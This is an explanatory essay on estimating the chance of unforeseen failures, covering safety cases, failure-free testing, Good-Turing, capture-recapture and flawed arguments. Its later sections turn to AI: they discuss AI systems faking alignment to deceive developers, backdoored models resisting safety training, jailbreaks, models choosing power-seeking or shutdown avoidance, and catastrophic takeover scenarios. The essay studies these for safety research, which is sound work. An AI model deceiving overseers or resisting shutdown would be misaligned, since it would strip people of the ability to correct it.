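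Even when every claim has good support, small doubts add up. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims it depends on, provided the claims together guarantee it. With 20 claims, each 99 percent certain, the doubt about the conclusion could be as high as 20 percent. This is a good reason to keep the number of assumptions small, even when each one is supported.

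### Does the endless list come back?

In his slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) says that an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt". This seems to require another complete list, of flaws in an argument rather than failures in a machine. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a similar rule to AI, under which a safety case is incomplete until engineers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

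Bloomfield and Rushby say that an argument falls short of their standard if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. No argument could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because such doubts are always possible. Elsewhere they require only that there be no remaining credible doubt that would change the conclusion, which is sometimes achievable. In the later paper, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a search for hazards "can never be declared perfect", and that confidence may therefore be less than total.

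Gohar, Hunter and colleagues tried to make the search more systematic in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). They collected defeaters from six safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories: logical fallacies, problems of context, weak evidence, faulty requirements, flaws in the system's structure, deliberate attacks, and uncertainty. The last includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a drone misidentify obstacles. Nobody could investigate a defeater that vague, and including it completes the classification only in the way that "anything else" completes a list of failures. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may also discourage people from thinking of new defeaters, and six arguments are a small basis for a general scheme.

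A year later, in *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) proposed a standard form for recording each defeater's source, underlying assumptions, triggering conditions, response and any remaining risk. They complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". One of their own, much more specific examples concerns a drone that detects obstacles by combining data from radar, a camera and other aircraft's radio signals. Its safety case assumed that several sensors are more reliable than one, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them made their shared errors worse. The recommended response is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the Sun, though this isn't possible on every drone, and some risk of missing another aircraft remains. Like Knight and Leveson's experiment, this defeater challenges the assumption that separate sources of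 information fail independently.

Gohar and colleagues don't aim for a complete set of cards. They admit that people could fill in cards for trivial defeaters and leave out serious ones to make a system look safer than it is. They tried the cards on two systems and left studies of other users for later, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help engineers find anything they would have missed.

The list of possible defeaters is also endless, but it is easier to work with than a list of failure modes. Each defeater has to undermine something the argument uses, so most differences between New York and Los Angeles are not defeaters. Refuting one defeater can also deal with many failure modes, just as one flow alarm covers every kind of blockage in a pipe.

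That leaves claims such as "these are the only things to consider". Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers who can't support such a claim should add a placeholder for "other doubts", so that readers can see the gap. This is honest, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

They also suggest asking a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier task, because it needs only one strong defeater. If it tries hard and finds none, the engineers have some evidence that they haven't missed much. But the two teams may have the same blind spots, as the students in Virginia and California did. A team with different training would be better, as the British study of hospital antibiotics suggests.

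## How can the chance of an unlisted failure be estimated?

If a second team searches hard for unlisted failures and finds none, that is some evidence that the list is nearly complete, but it doesn't show how likely the remaining failures are. Statisticians can sometimes estimate that likelihood from how long a system has run without failing, or from the pattern of the failures people have already found.

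### Three divided by n

Suppose an emergency valve has opened correctly in all 1,000 of its tests. This is strong evidence against a high failure rate but almost no evidence against a very low one.

If *p* is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would give only a 5 percent chance of no failures in *n* tests. By the rule of three, this value is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the valve, it is 3/1,000, or one failure in 333 tries. A valve that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test.

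This calculation doesn't require a list of failure modes. It includes failures caused by rust, ice, a careless mechanic or anything else, even causes nobody has thought of, provided they occur as often in the tests as they will in use. It also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same and that one trial doesn't affect the next.

The rule calls for an impractical amount of testing when the required failure rate is very low. Airliner equipment, for example, is supposed to cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. But to show by testing alone that equipment meets it, engineers would need three billion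 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but the wait can still be impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies running, and 114 years with 10,000. They thought few projects could afford more than ten copies.

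They also examined models that predict a program's reliability from the bugs its programmers have already fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the flight computer after 23 fixes. But testers would have to wait about 340,000 years to see the 23rd bug.

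Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so later fixes improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years.

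N-version programming, with a majority vote among three programs, doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together only a few times in ten billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli note that someone could test the system for 100 years and probably never see this happen. (The chance of seeing no such failure is about 92 percent.) The tester might then conclude that the failures were independent and believe the system is hundreds of times safer than it is.

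Testing is more promising for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would take only about 1.3 years of testing on average to reveal a failure at the flight computer's required failure rate. A flight control program receives about ten inputs a second, so testers can't save much time by supplying inputs faster than they arrive in use.

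Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their retrospective article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that engineers can now run very large numbers of simulated tests. The doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini add that some readers wrongly thought they meant to set one numerical limit for all systems.

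### Adding earlier evidence

Engineers seldom know nothing about a system before they test it. Bayesian statisticians represent what someone believes beforehand as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another *t* hours is

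*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, must more or less believe before the test begins that the system will last a million hours.

The prior therefore matters a great deal, and people can easily put more into it than they know. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask only for a limited statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement. They calculate with whichever one gives the least favourable answer, a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. If there are no failures in *n* trials, their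 result for the confidence that the failure rate is no worse than *p* becomes

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no worse than a stricter target, ε.

Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000. The rule of three requires 3,000 trials. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident needs about 830 to reach 95 percent confidence, while one who starts 50 percent confident needs about 3,270. The comparison is rough because "95 percent" has two meanings. In the rule of three, it means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. In the Bayesian calculation, it is the probability that the system meets the limit.

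The saving in test time is worthwhile for modest targets. But for a target of one failure in a billion hours, an assessor who was already 90 percent confident of one in ten billion would still need about 830 million hours of testing, or 95,000 years. If she started out 95 percent confident, she would need no testing, and her conclusion would depend entirely on the basis for that initial confidence.

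The developer's record could provide an estimate only if we knew that its earlier products had met the one-in-a-billion target, and nobody could have known that without the same impossible amount of testing. With no other information, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that the next product will meet the target, after *n* out of *n* earlier products did, as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90 percent confidence, if the projects were similar enough.

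A more practical approach is to ask for less confidence at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that regulators who certify a new aircraft need confidence only in, say, its first six months of service, when few copies are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights by 2014, far more than any test programme could include. This approach seems sensible, although the first passengers still have to rely mostly on evidence from design and early testing.

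Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to assessors who doubt that the tests are independent. But better statistics can't make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can intervene for no reason or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor can't tell which mistake it made. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can end up dangerously overconfident.

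### Kinds seen only once

Many systems fail fairly often in familiar ways, and people want to know whether the next failure will be of a new kind. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this sort of problem from their wartime work on codes. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in *n* trials, then

chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

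If a hospital has 200 incident reports, and eight kinds of incident appear only once among them, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 8/200, or 4 percent. This is because, if the 200 reports are shuffled, the last one differs in kind from all the others only if it is one of those eight, which has a 4 percent chance. The 201st report has nearly the same chance of being a new kind, provided that incidents keep happening in the same way and each report is independent of the others.

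Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies this to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on random inputs to find faults. He compares it to ecology, where a biologist who catches many insect species only once can expect that many more are undiscovered. His "species" are the paths that the software takes through its instructions, together with whether it crashes.

Böhme ran a fuzzer named AFL on a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Only one input had followed each of 447 paths, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was

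447 / 63,600,000 ≈ 7 in a million

An input that crashed the program would count as a new species, so the estimated chance that the next input reveals a new species is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash. After 24 hours, this estimate was about 8 in 10 million. Böhme found it much steadier than the time since the last discovery, which many testers watch. The time since AFL's last new path was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark but 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths had become much rarer.

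A tester who cares only about crashes can get a smaller upper limit from the same data. None of the 63.6 million inputs caused a crash, so the rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 21 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful when she wants to know how much of the program's behaviour is still unseen, or when she has already seen some crashes and wants to know the chance of a new kind.

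AFL doesn't strictly meet the method's assumption, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. Böhme tested several estimates on six programs, for a combined 8.2 months, and found that they were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. But in one run, a related formula underestimated how much of the image program's code AFL would reach. After ten minutes, AFL had reached 70.5 percent, and the formula predicted 71.7 percent at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3 percent, because AFL had suddenly found a way into a new part of the program.

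Böhme also says his estimates cover only inputs that AFL can generate. Even among those, a low chance per random input gives little assurance if an attacker can choose the input, as with the program that accepts one kilobyte of data. The estimates also don't measure how much harm a new kind of failure would do.

### Two teams and their overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking them, letting them go, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. This is called capture-recapture. Engineers can do the same with faults if two teams inspect the same system separately:

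total faults ≈ (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) / faults found by both

Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Team B found half of the faults on team A's list, so if it also found half of all the faults, its 15 faults are half the total, which is therefore 30. The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain unlisted.

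With numbers this small, chance makes a big difference. If the teams had happened to share 8 faults instead of 10, the estimate would have been 37 or 38. If they had shared 12, it would have been 25.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the system also has 20 faults that neither team has the training to recognise. The teams' lists and the estimate of 30 would not change, but the system would have 50 faults.

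The estimate can be too low even if the teams have no common training and never speak to each other. Imagine 40 faults, of which 20 are easy to find and 20 are hard. Each team has an 80 percent chance of finding any easy fault and a 10 percent chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team will find 18 faults, and 13 of them will be on both lists. The formula then gives

18 × 18 / 13 ≈ 25

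The teams have found 23 different faults, so only two seem to remain, but there are really 17. The cause is uneven difficulty, as Knight and Leveson suspected with their 27 programs. A fault that one team finds is probably an easy one, so the other team is more likely to find it too.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the software and the other on the wiring, their lists of 20 and 15 faults might have only two in common, and the formula would give a total of 150.

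Ecologists have a related estimate, called Chao1, that needs only one set of observations. It uses the number of kinds seen once, *f*₁, and the number seen twice, *f*₂:

total kinds ≈ kinds seen so far + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If many kinds have appeared once and few have appeared twice, there are probably many more to find. After 12 hours on Böhme's image program, AFL had found 447 paths once and 70 paths twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the same formula gives about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high. The estimates are useful but rough. A tester who stopped after a day because she seemed to have found 98 percent of the paths would have missed more than she thought.

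The chance of failure also depends on how often each remaining fault causes an error, so counting the faults isn't enough to estimate it. Five faults that each cause an error once every 5,000 years may matter less than one that causes an error every week.

### When the argument may be flawed

People often calculate a very small chance of disaster from a theory, with no trials to count. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explain in *Probing the Improbable* why nobody should take such a figure at face value. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance if its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

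P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(*X* | not *A*) is the chance if it isn't.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

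Error rates in other fields offer a rough check on the guess that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. One analysis that the three researchers cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Neither figure is strong direct evidence about physicists' risk calculations, but long calculations give people many opportunities for mistakes. An argument that a particle collider was safe needed about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. The researchers also cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a bad model and attribute the failure to lithium-7. That explanation is probably wrong, so their own paper probably contains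 a mistake, although it doesn't affect the formula.

The obvious objection is that P(*X* | not *A*) is a guess. The answer depends on it almost entirely, as this table shows for a report that gives one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
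| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

Ord and his colleagues concede the point, writing that few people would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what value to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay about risk assessment, responds to similar complaints by arguing that decision-makers often have only rough expert estimates and that doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are true, but they don't make any particular guess reliable.

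The method in the first row of the table avoids guessing by assuming the worst. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in engineering, where a designer estimates the chance that an assumption holds and treats the system as failing whenever the assumption doesn't hold. This works well if the assumption is very likely to hold and engineers can test that assumption. For a catastrophe, the upper limit it gives on the chance of failure is usually too high to be useful.

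A better starting point is the estimate one would have made without the argument, because a flawed argument may leave us no better informed than before. For an ordinary bridge, that might be the rate at which similar bridges collapse. An experiment unlike any other may have no such record. We then can't use the formula to calculate the true risk, but we can still use it to work out what someone defending the original figure must show. To keep the total close to one in a billion, she must show either that a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument failed, or that the argument is far more reliable than most.

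When the original estimate is one in a billion, uncertainty is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, because almost any other plausible value is higher. The objection that uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it is fair when the original estimate is 50 percent.

Researchers can also reduce the risk from a flaw in one argument by finding a second argument, as the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider did. The second argument helps less if it shares a mistake with the first.

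### Tests in clear weather

Failure-free testing, Good-Turing and capture-recapture all use a sample to estimate what remains unseen in the place the sample came from. By themselves, they provide no information about places that differ in relevant ways.

Suppose an automatic landing system has made 3,000 landings in clear weather without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 failure in 1,000 clear landings. An airline then wants to use the system at an airport where one landing in ten takes place in fog. The chance of failure per landing there is

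0.9 × (chance in clear weather) + 0.1 × (chance in fog)

Based on the tests, the first part is at most about 0.0009. The second could be as high as 0.1. Another million successful landings in clear weather would reduce the limit on the first part to almost zero but would not change the limit on the second.

The other two methods have the same weakness. A kind of failure that happens only in fog can't appear in a sample of landings in clear weather, so it doesn't affect the Good-Turing estimate. Two teams that study only those landings will both miss it, and their lists may still overlap enough to suggest that few kinds of failure are missing.

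The landing calculation has the same form as the formula for flawed arguments, with *A* standing for "the weather is like the weather in the tests". The airline can at least count how often fog occurs, but to estimate the chance of failure in fog, it needs either tests in fog or a reason to think fog makes no difference.

It is hard to find good reasons to expect software to be as reliable in a new environment as it was in an old one. An engineer can test a steel beam with a heavier load than it will ever carry and have good grounds for trusting it with a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on a program in a way that would allow the same inference. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

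*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor states the missing assumption and assigns it a probability. A self-driving vehicle moves to a setting where 9 percent of situations are difficult, down from 14 percent. The assessor starts 80 percent confident that the vehicle is reliable enough, and uses the drop to justify 90 percent confidence in an assumption that connects its performance in the two settings. With 200 failure-free tests in the new setting and none from the old one, her confidence that the vehicle is safe enough is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free tests from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 percent, but then it levels off because more of these tests can't remove her doubt about whether they apply to the new setting. Failure-free tests in the new setting avoid that doubt because they are direct evidence about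 the conditions the vehicle will face.

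## Do the failures of weaker AI systems reveal those of stronger ones?

An automatic landing system stays the same when it moves to a foggy airport. AI developers often have to extrapolate further, because they learn what goes wrong with one model and then build a more capable one. They can correct serious failures before they do much damage if each one appears in a milder form first. But if some failures appear only in highly capable systems, good results from weaker systems may be a poor reason to trust stronger ones.

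### Early warnings or proof

Participants in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion, argued over which of these to expect. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.) One participant, who put more faith in theory than in tests, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can expect to prove outright that an AI will be beneficial.
2. A system's behaviour may change abruptly once it is about as generally intelligent as a person, and especially once it can understand its own training and goals.
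3. Tests on systems below that level would then be a poor guide to systems above it.
4. That leaves mathematical analysis as the only good way to predict how very capable systems will behave.

The argument depends mostly on the abrupt change, which the theorist called very plausible but did not demonstrate. The conclusion is also too strong. Someone replied that developers could test systems at the human level too, unless AI passes that level within about a day or nobody can tell when it gets there. People also reason about evolution without proof or experiment, and the theorist agreed that these are not the only two options.

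Another participant was more optimistic about trial and error. They argued that milder failures with the same underlying cause will come before any failure that could end humanity, and that people will notice, understand and fix the milder ones. The argument depends on all of these claims being true. The participant expected the most disagreement about the fixes, since developers might treat only the symptoms.

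The theorist objected mainly to the idea that milder failures come first. Very capable systems might have different kinds of problems from weaker ones, and the theorist saw no reason to expect all of them to appear earlier in a form that people would survive. Someone else doubted that people would always notice a warning. An AI's skills may be very uneven, so people might underestimate a system that can't hold a conversation but is extremely good at making secret long-term plans. The optimist thought long-term planning would be one of the last abilities AI systems acquired.

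The optimist also argued that developers should expect warnings, because a system that works against them must at some point have learned that this is worth doing, and they could notice when it learned this. This argument assumes that people build capable systems by training them, as they do now.

The theorist answered that a system can become dangerous just by getting better at what it already does. Suppose developers train a news app to get clicks, as a rough measure of whether readers like the articles. A weak system may only be able to get more clicks by suggesting better articles, while a stronger one may find that making people angry works better. The goal hasn't changed, and nothing in the weaker system's behaviour looked wrong. The optimist replied that recommendation systems had already gone wrong in similar ways, so people in charge of a more powerful system should know about the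 danger and want a good reason to think it won't recur. That is a fair answer for kinds of failure people have already seen, but not for new ones.

The theorist asked for a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that would together rule out a catastrophe, rather than a complete list of failures. Some of these assumptions might be mathematical results that limit how often a trained system makes certain errors. The standard was this high because a catastrophe would be much worse than losing an AI's benefits. Switching a system on therefore requires a strong argument, while a rough one is enough to justify leaving it off.

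The optimist found this standard reasonable and conceded that the argument from early warnings could not provide more than 99 percent confidence. But the optimist thought developers would almost certainly release very capable AI with less confidence than anyone would like, so the standard made little difference to what researchers should do. The two may also have disagreed about whether useful proofs were achievable. Much of their dispute therefore arose because one was asking what would justify a guarantee while the other was forecasting what would probably happen.

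Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a similar forecast that month in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He estimated a chance of about 90 percent that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those worried about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, which would let researchers correct problems as they arose. He called the figure extremely rough. Even if it is right, the remaining risk of up to 10 percent is far higher than engineers accept for a bridge.

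### The first critical try

The best-known argument against relying on early warnings is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Developers can learn from a weak system's failures because they survive them. Yudkowsky argues that above some level of capability, a misaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. He concludes that alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

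He asks for much less than a proof or perfect safety. He writes that he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he claims that developers are not on course to achieve even that.

Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in highly capable systems, and others to return after developers have patched them in weaker systems. One of his examples is a system that behaves well to deceive its programmers. He says that if we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems in very advanced AI. About half of the problems would then first appear after systems had begun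 to deceive people, when good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of safety. But that proportion comes entirely from the guess, so it can't support the claim that many problems appear late.

Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky says this would help to the extent that they foresee all the problems, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still work in the stronger system. To foresee all the problems, developers would need a list that included every one, though it could also include problems that never occur. A partial list would still help with the problems on it.

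Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could still learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand. *AGI Ruin* accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the two disagree about how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones.

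Engineers have succeeded on a first try before. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes how often the Apollo programme's equipment broke. Engines failed and metal sheets warped at simulated space temperatures, and engineers kept testing and changing the parts until they stopped breaking. Nobody could fully rehearse a crewed Moon landing, but the first attempt worked. This supports Christiano, since the engineers learned nearly everything they needed from earlier failures. However, they already knew a lot about how the Moon differs from the Earth, and the Moon doesn't behave differently during a test, as an AI system might. A failed landing would also have killed two people, while a failure of a powerful AI system could kill everyone.

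Conjecture identifies six assumptions that scientists usually make without thinking about them, and suspects that all six fail for very powerful AI. Two are that people can study a thing directly and that they can safely try again. People can't directly study a system that doesn't exist yet, and waiting until it does is sensible only if trying again is safe. Conjecture concludes that developers must either solve the problem before running such a system or find a guarantee that each attempt will be safe. This follows if the danger is as great as Conjecture thinks. If early versions could cause only limited harm, developers could learn from them in the ordinary way.

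### Warnings and repairs

Experiments on existing models provide some evidence about whether warnings come early and whether repairs work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites several. In 2024, one team reported tentative evidence that AI systems may pretend to share people's goals. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of an AI deceiving its programmers, and the evidence came from a system far too weak to kill everyone. In 2025, another team found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in unrelated ways. Other researchers soon began to understand this surprising failure by connecting it to patterns associated with "evil" characters that the model had learned in earlier training.

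Repairs have a worse record. In another 2024 experiment cited by Dung and Mai, researchers trained models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in their instructions. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove this behaviour, even though the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the models. However, a fault that people plant on purpose may be harder to remove than one that arises by accident. Users can also still get language models to break their rules with carefully worded requests, known as jailbreaks, despite a great deal of work to prevent it.

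These cases support the optimist's claim that some failures appear early, but give less support to the claim that people will fix them. They don't help us estimate how many failures appear late, because the failures observed in today's models can't include any that only stronger models will have.

### Rare behaviour in the same model

A model can also fail after release in a way it never did in tests, simply because far more people are using it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to predict such failures.

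A language model's output is partly random, so a request that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each query in a test, then estimate the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, they assume that

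−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants. This comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century. The researchers fit the constants to the ten most dangerous queries in their test.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 succeeds one time in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again for every further tenfold increase, we get:

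| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the measured probabilities would still show a risk of failure.

The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on its Claude models with queries asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close. A simpler method based on a bell curve underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the researchers'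 method.

The average error in the wider range of settings was a factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale. Since 72 percent of the forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten at most, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average, assuming both figures describe the same forecasts. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms. But over a billion queries, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 failures, while a rate of one in three billion would probably produce none.

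In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because this is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Their predictions of whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75 percent of cases. They also forecast fairly accurately how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. But those forecasts were based on invented multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently when given a real task.

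The method assumes that test queries come from the same source as queries in actual use. The researchers did not study attackers who learn from failed attempts or people who find new uses for a model. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as their tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

It also requires measuring very small probabilities, which normally takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed by altering the model to misbehave more often. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give those same answers. The original's risk is then 20 percent divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate a risk of about that size from 500 answers, whereas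 they would have needed 10,000 answers from the original model to expect one harmful answer.

They first asked five fairly small models 313 harmful questions without jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3 percent harmfully. When the models answered each question 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions and Olmo to 17.9 percent. Some of this increase may be false alarms, because another AI model judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of the questions even if the tested model never answered harmfully. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge made fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

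Angell and colleagues also found that a harmless rewording of a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. The probability measured for one question is therefore a poor guide to the probability for similar questions. The researchers could still predict the average and worst risks for new questions by combining many measurements.

Both methods work because the failure already has a small, measurable probability in the tested model. If a weak model can't do something dangerous at all, there is no probability to measure, so these methods can't show whether the next model will do it.

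### Safeguards that fail together

If nobody can foresee every failure, developers might use several safeguards and hope that at least one works. Like the reactor's emergency pumps, these safeguards give much less protection if they tend to fail together. Engineers can test how often pumps fail together, but nobody can yet test safeguards on an AI much more capable than any that exists.

Dung and Mai therefore compared seven alignment techniques by asking under what conditions each might fail. Three of the techniques train a model with feedback, which may come from people, from another AI that follows written rules, or from a weaker supervisor. The others are:

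- *debate*, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge;
- *representation engineering*, in which researchers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty;
- *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains things and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals;
- *iterated amplification*, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs and developers use the combined result to train a stronger one.

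Three of the seven conditions they considered are especially relevant to extrapolation from weak systems to strong ones:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | All three kinds of feedback, debate, and perhaps Scientist AI |
| A model begins to fake good behaviour early in its training | All three kinds of feedback, and representation engineering |
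| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three kinds of feedback are the easiest to add to current models, but they have nearly all the same weaknesses. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than one would expect from three methods.

Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each might work under conditions where the other fails. But they think that under each of the seven conditions, at most one of the two would clearly work, and neither would if good behaviour in training failed to carry over. The combination would therefore cover more conditions but wouldn't provide a backup for any of them. As far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had yet used debate in a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses in theory, but could be so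 costly or limit performance so much that companies choose something else.

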